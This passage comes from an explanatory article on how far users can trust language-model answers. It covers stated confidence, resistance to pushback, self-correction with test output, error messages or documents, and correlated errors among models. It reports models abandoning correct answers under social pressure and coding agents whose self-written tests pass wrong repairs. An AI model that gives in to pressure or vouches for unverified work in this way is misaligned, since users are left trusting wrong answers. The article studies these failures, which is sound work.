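| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1%, 11.4% | 39.2%, 34.4% | 13.7%, 17.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1%, 15.6% | 24.5%, 14.4% | 11.5%, 30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7%, 27.2% | 72.1%, 71.1% | 79.3%, 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2%, 19.4% | 41.8%, 20.5% | 41.4%, 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1%, 21.6% | 59.5%, 40.4% | 63.1%, 33.9% |

Without a remedy, five of the six models resisted less when they had to state their confidence. These results may not be stable, because the effect on Mistral changed direction between tests. On medical questions, asking the untrained model to state its confidence raised its resistance from 4.7% to 28.1% in the main test but lowered it from 33.6% to 18.5% in this second test.

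Every argument in the study was for a wrong answer, so the 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini doesn't show whether the trained model would still accept a valid correction.

Users who want a confidence figure should probably ask for it before they start to argue with the model. Asking early avoids the possible harm, and a figure given after four rounds of pressure is partly a result of that pressure.

### Telling the model to be cautious

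Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tested whether a general warning lowers a model's confidence. They took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and added notes of increasing strength. The mildest note said that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. The questions, options and right answers stayed the same. The table compares results without a note and with the strongest note.

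| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Wrong with high confidence (share of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.2% |

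The questions weren't missing any information and accuracy barely changed, so a well-calibrated model had little reason to lower its confidence. GPT-5's confidence was already slightly below its accuracy, so ignoring the note was arguably correct. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models failed to take in the uncertainty, but the real problem is that Mistral was already overconfident before the warning, with 99% confidence and 50% accuracy.

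The note had a larger effect on two models than the averages suggest. GPT-4o-mini's highly confident errors fell from 124 to 81 out of 500, although it made slightly more errors overall. GPT-4o's highly confident errors fell from 90 to 65. This helps a user only if confidence fell more on wrong answers than on right ones, and these figures don't show whether it did.

A harder test removed the right option and let the models choose "insufficient information" instead. GPT-5's average confidence dropped to 69%, but Llama's rose to 97%. None of the five models chose the new option more than 39% of the time. Its wording may have made some of them less likely to choose it, since the question still contained enough information and only the right answer was missing.

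### Deciding which answers to check

A stated confidence is most useful when there are more answers than the user has time to check. It only needs to be lower, on the whole, for wrong answers than for right ones. In the medical test without a note, GPT-5 made 86 errors and gave high confidence to only 17 of them, so a user who checked all its less confident answers would catch the other 69. That might mean a lot of checking, because GPT-5's average confidence was only 81% and it probably gave many right answers less than high confidence too. Checking Mistral's less confident answers would catch 2 of its 251 errors.

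A model's confidence estimates can be far too high and still rank problems usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Some of this overconfidence comes from selecting problems with high estimates, which favours those whose estimates are too high.

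The estimates were more accurate as a ranking of the problems than as probabilities. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 17 problems with estimates of at least 75% included four of the nine successes, so someone who tried only those would have found 44% of the solutions with about 20% of the effort. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few successes, and five of the nine came from two groups of closely related problems. If the estimates were unrelated to success, at least four of the nine successes would still fall among those 17 problems about 7% of the time.

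The size of the figure matters again when the user has to decide whether a single answer is worth checking. If a check costs h and an undetected error costs L, checking pays when

(1 − p)L > h.

Suppose a check takes 6 minutes and an error would waste an hour. Checking then saves time on average if the answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. GPT-5.6-sol's answers with a stated confidence of 98% were right only 83% of the time, so accepting one without checking would waste about 10 minutes on average. The user should therefore check it, even though its stated confidence is above 90%. A record of how often the model's answers at a given stated confidence have been right, on the user's own kind of question, is more useful than the stated confidence alone.

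### How readers respond to hedges

Most chatbot replies state no confidence percentage, so readers judge reliability from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. With ordinary explanations of multiple-choice answers, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They rated a right answer above a wrong one only about 59–60% of the time, while the models' word probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

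The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose as the model expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at spotting errors. Asking for more detail may therefore make a user trust an answer more without helping them judge whether it is correct.

People seem to take some hedges almost as refusals. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often readers relied on an answer after different openings:

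| Opening | Readers who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% could not. If a model says "I'm not sure" before an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, most readers will dismiss the answer even though it is worth checking.

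Hedges help when they match the model's real chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which the wording fit the model's word probability. Readers' estimates were then closer to the true accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the actual experiment, the researchers chose the hedges, and readers followed them whether or not they fit the model's probability. Most readers had no knowledge of their own to use. They chose the model's answer on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they had rejected were right 39% of the time.

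## Follow-ups that bring in new information

Users give the model new information when they paste in an error message from running its code, share a source they found, or mention a detail they had left out. A correct program rarely fails a test, so a failure is strong evidence of a mistake. "Are you sure?" doesn't provide such evidence, because a user can ask it whether the answer is right or wrong.

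Suppose a program has an 80% chance of being right, and the tests fail 70% of wrong programs and 2% of right ones (tests can contain mistakes too). If the program fails, the chance that it is right drops to about 10%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 93%. At the rates Huang found in real conversations, a user's objection should lower the chance only from 80% to about 76%.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the older research and found the same divide. Self-correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback from code interpreters, logic programs or search engines. No major study had shown it working on general tasks when the model wrote the feedback on its own answer. Some studies that seemed to show success had used the right answers to decide what to revise, and others had started from weak prompts that were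 easy to improve on. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could revise well enough but could not produce reliable feedback. In later experiments, however, models given accurate feedback often did no better than models that started again, which casts some doubt on the claim that they revise well enough.

### Why pressure can't sort right answers from wrong ones

Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that keeping only the good revisions a model makes under pressure is as hard as knowing which of its original answers were right. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched after seeing that three other respondents had all chosen the reverse. A filter that blocked this switch would have to detect that the first answer was right. The same is true for every harmful revision, because a revision is harmful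 exactly when it abandons a right answer.

Hu measured how well models can make that judgment. Across six model families, the best signal, such as stated confidence or a probe of the model's internal state, ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64–89% of the time. One filter caught about 95% of harmful revisions but also blocked most of the useful ones. A classifier trained on one model's explanations for switching answers did no better than chance.

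An imperfect filter can still raise accuracy if harmful revisions greatly outnumber useful ones. But a test or a document avoids the problem by adding information about the answer that the model lacked. Hu also counts solving the question again from scratch as new information, which fits Lee's finding that models corrected more errors when they had room to reason.

### One bug, three replies

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the model writes one that sorts the list and returns `xs[len(xs) // 2]`. List positions start at zero and `//` divides and rounds down, so the function correctly returns 2 for [1, 2, 3]. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, but the median of an even-length list is normally the average of the two middle values, which is 2.5 here.

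Asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no hint that even-length lists are the problem. The model may find the bug by checking carefully, or it may reply that the function sorts the list and takes the middle value, which is a fair description of the code but leaves the bug in place.

Suppose the user notices that 3 is too high and asks, "Shouldn't it be `len(xs) // 2 - 1`?" If the model accepts this change, the function returns 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4], which is still wrong, and 1 for [1, 2, 3], which it used to get right. The suggestion seems plausible because it changes the line that contains the bug and lowers a result that was too high.

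A failing test, such as "For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returned 3, but it should return 2.5," is more useful because it rules out both the original code and the user's proposed correction. It also makes the right fix almost obvious, because 2.5 is halfway between the two middle values.

The test still depends on the user. The program did return 3, but the expected value of 2.5 is the user's claim, and if it is wrong, the user has supplied a wrong answer. A test also checks only the inputs it includes. The original function passes a test on [1, 2, 3]. A function that returns the mean passes that test and the one on [1, 2, 3, 4], but for [1, 2, 3, 10] it returns 4 instead of 2.5.

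### What an error message adds to a failure

Running a test tells the user whether another attempt is needed, and the output may also show the model what to fix. To separate these benefits, Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small code models up to eight further attempts at 378 short programming tasks. Some attempts started with only the task, while others also included the failed program and either a notice that it was wrong or the test output. In every version, the attempts stopped once a program passed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

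| Model | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Failed program, "wrong" | Failed program, test output | Test output, then a written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Most of the gain came from knowing which programs had failed. Adding the test output to a simple notice of failure brought no measurable improvement, and the two smaller models did worse when they could see their failed program. Models that saw it returned a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for fresh attempts. Seeing the failed program hurt better models less, presumably because their programs were closer to working. The differences at 7B are too small to mean much.

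Fresh attempts could work here because Verma, unlike Tran in the trivia experiment, let the models vary their output.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) did find that the content of the feedback mattered. It tested even smaller models on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. The models solved 8 cases when shown only a failing program, and 26 when also shown facts from running it. They also solved 26 with fresh attempts, so the feedback had only made up for the harm of showing them the failed program.

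Li and Li (2026) found the same thing in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* using Lean, a proof checker that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. They gave Qwen3.6-27B four tries at each of 167 hard problems it had failed before, and varied what the prompt contained besides the theorem and a request for a complete proof.

| Added to the prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
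| Nothing | 45 |
| Notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 |
| Notice and the failed proof | 18 |
| Notice, the failed proof and Lean's error message | 40 |
| Notice, the failed proof and an error message from another problem | 26–27 |
| Notice and the error message, without the proof | 41 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 |

Showing the model a failed proof reduced the number of problems it solved. Adding the matching error message recovered most of that loss, while adding an unrelated one recovered much less. None of these additions did better than simply asking for a proof. The matching message helped most on 50 problems where the failed proof used an outdated version of Lean's language, raising the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117 problems, it raised the number from 10 to 15. DeepSeek-Prover, a model built for proofs, gained nothing from the messages.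 It solved 34 of its 137 problems when it started afresh, 14 when it saw its failed proof, and 12 when it also saw the error message.

These models had no special training for the experiment, and Qwen ran with reasoning switched off. A system designed to work from error messages may use them better. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), for example, repeatedly checks its proofs with Lean and repairs them.

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) found that feedback worked better than a fresh start when models wrote programs for tasks such as lifting and stacking objects. Fresh attempts recovered about 70% of failures, while attempts with short feedback suited to the task recovered 89.7%. When the model also had to edit its failed program, recovery fell to 21.4%, though the instructions changed at the same time. Feedback labelled for a different kind of failure worked about as well as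 feedback with the right label, so it may have helped more as general advice about the task than as a diagnosis.

### When wrong work passes the check

A program can run without an error and still be wrong. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), models wrote code to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Even under the best of four conditions, 18 of the 87 programs that ran gave a wrong figure. A user who only pastes in error messages would not have questioned those 18 figures. When a program crashed, including the error message in the retry made little difference. Retries with the message produced the exact figure in 14 of 20 cases, compared with 10 of 15 without it.

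Models can also write tests that miss their own mistakes. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 200 real software bugs to fix. The agents fixed 69.75% on average when they could run code freely and 68.5% when told not to run the project's tests, a difference well within chance. Among the repairs that failed the official tests, 81–100% had passed the agent's own checks. More than half of all cases needed only one edit, so there was often nothing for a test to improve.

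An agent that has misunderstood a bug may well write a test that repeats the misunderstanding. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes model-written tests as noisy and tied to the incorrect code they were written alongside. A test that comes from the user, or that existed before the agent started, wasn't shaped by the agent's misunderstanding.

Calculators and proof checkers also check less than users may assume. In the dice problem, a calculator will correctly compute both 4 × 1/6 (67%) and 1 − (5/6)⁴ (51.8%), so it can't show which formula answers the question. A short program that simulates a million sets of four throws could, because it would give about 51.8% without using either formula. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it receives, so if the model mistranslated the user's question, a valid proof will answer a different one.

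### Documents and directions

In the Eurostat experiment, a description of the data helped far more than error messages did. With the description, the share of wrong figures among programs that ran fell from 65% to 33%, and the number of runs that selected the wrong part of the data fell from 39 to four. The description contained codes that the models needed but could neither remember nor work out. In Tran's trivia test, a retrieved sentence likewise helped mainly when it contained the answer.

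Kamoi and colleagues point out that a document can often be supplied with the first question instead of in a follow-up. Some studies gave models search results only when they revised their answers and credited the improvement to self-correction, although the models could have used the same results to write a better first answer.

A user may also be able to say where the mistake is. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models struggled to locate even clear-cut reasoning mistakes, but that accuracy rose across five reasoning tasks when the models were given the location. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble identifying the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they were also given a correct solution. A follow-up such as "Check the third line" therefore gives the model information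 it has trouble finding itself, provided that the third line is wrong.

More detailed feedback can improve accuracy substantially. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let models retry wrong answers up to ten times, with comments from another model that had the correct answer but couldn't reveal it. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems with these comments, compared with 46.6% when the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!" On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5% with the comments and 85.9% without them.

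The 85.9% is surprisingly low because GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right by its fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues saw models return to rejected options on other multiple-choice tests. Even with detailed comments, every model stopped improving before it had fixed all the errors it could. For two versions of Claude 3.7, the researchers attributed 63–100% of the remaining errors, depending on the test, to the model not using good feedback.

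The usefulness of comments on code depends heavily on what the commenter knows. In *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o compared a model's program with a correct one and commented as an expert would. Over ten rounds of this feedback, GPT-4's success rate rose from 46.0% to 92.5%. A user who had a correct program wouldn't need the model's, but an experienced programmer can often see what is wrong without seeing a correct version.

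Users' comments also help models fix faulty replies. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without the user's comment and 89% with it, while a small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. As in the experiments by Jiang and Han, every reply had something to fix, so the figures don't show how a mistaken comment would affect a good reply.

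### Checking without the draft

If a model makes an error in a draft, its answers to questions about the draft tend to agree with the error. One remedy is to ask about each fact separately, in a context that doesn't include the draft. Kamoi and colleagues describe Chain-of-Verification, which works this way, as one of the few exceptions to their finding that models can't correct themselves unaided.

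Their example is a request for politicians born in New York. A model might list Hillary Clinton, who represented New York in the Senate but was born in Chicago. If asked to explain, it may go on to describe her New York career. If asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" in a new conversation, without its earlier answer in view, it will probably answer Chicago. The question has to leave out the claim as well as the draft, since "Was she born in New York?" would reintroduce the error.

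This works for lists because checking one item is easier than writing the whole list. A long derivation may not split as easily into parts that can be checked separately. The model also has to know the fact, and for the obscure facts that Sadi and colleagues tested, asking separately almost never produced the right answer.

A user can also ask the whole question again in several fresh conversations and see whether the answers agree. In Hu's tests, agreement among a model's own repeated answers was a weak guide to correctness, ranking right answers above wrong ones only 53–71% of the time. Using 24 answers instead of 6 brought no clear improvement. Repeating the question can reveal a guess, but it won't reveal a mistake the model makes consistently.

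Different models make many of the same mistakes, so they are less independent than they seem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

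When two models make the same errors, their agreement can be much weaker evidence that an answer is right. If two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 49% of questions and will choose the same wrong option on about 3%, so an answer they agree on will be right 94% of the time. But if they tend to fail on the same questions, both might be right on 60% and both wrong on 20%. If they choose the same wrong option in 87% of those shared failures, an answer they agree on will be right only about 78% of the time.

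Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of models used as judges were about as correlated across companies as within one company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors. Agreement between models can still help decide which answers to trust first, but *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) points out that it cannot reveal the questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer.

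The models' answers lose any independence they have if the models see each other's. In Hu's tests, models made about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions when shown a unanimous panel of wrong answers as when shown a mixed panel. Groups of models that discussed a question usually ended up right if most had started right. If most had started wrong, they ended up right at most 36% of the time, and adding more models didn't help. A user who wants a second opinion is therefore better off asking for it before showing either model the other's answer.

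### Details that only the user has

Sometimes the missing information is what the user wants. For example, some programmers want a median function to return the lower of the two middle values for an even-length list, so that the result is always a member of the list. The model can find this out by asking the user, but not by checking its work.

In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models ambiguous general questions from a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. Models that regularly asked clarifying questions found the intended meaning in 64–84% of cases, compared with 39% for K2-V2, which almost never asked. Not all of that gap comes from asking, because the models differed in other ways. The researchers also selected requests where a clarification would change the answer, which makes asking look more useful than it would be for ordinary requests.

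Models that asked more questions didn't necessarily do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right meaning 84% of the time with an average of 1.4 rounds of questions, while K2-Think V2 did so 74% of the time with an average of 4.1 rounds. When the user contradicted themselves, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed more than twice as many rounds, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%.

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one.

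| | No questions asked | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty passages accepted | 57% | 66% |

People who had answered questions accepted whole faulty replies more often (p = 0.034), but the difference for individual faulty passages could be chance (p = 0.12). They also accepted correct replies more often, by a similar margin. So they were more willing to use a reply unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, although they didn't report trusting the assistant more.

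People were most likely to miss a fault in a part of the reply that the assistant had asked about. For example, after answering a question about how they wanted the lock installed, they would read a passage that followed their preference but missed the deadline. They accepted 72% of faulty passages on topics the assistant had asked about and 59% of those on other topics.
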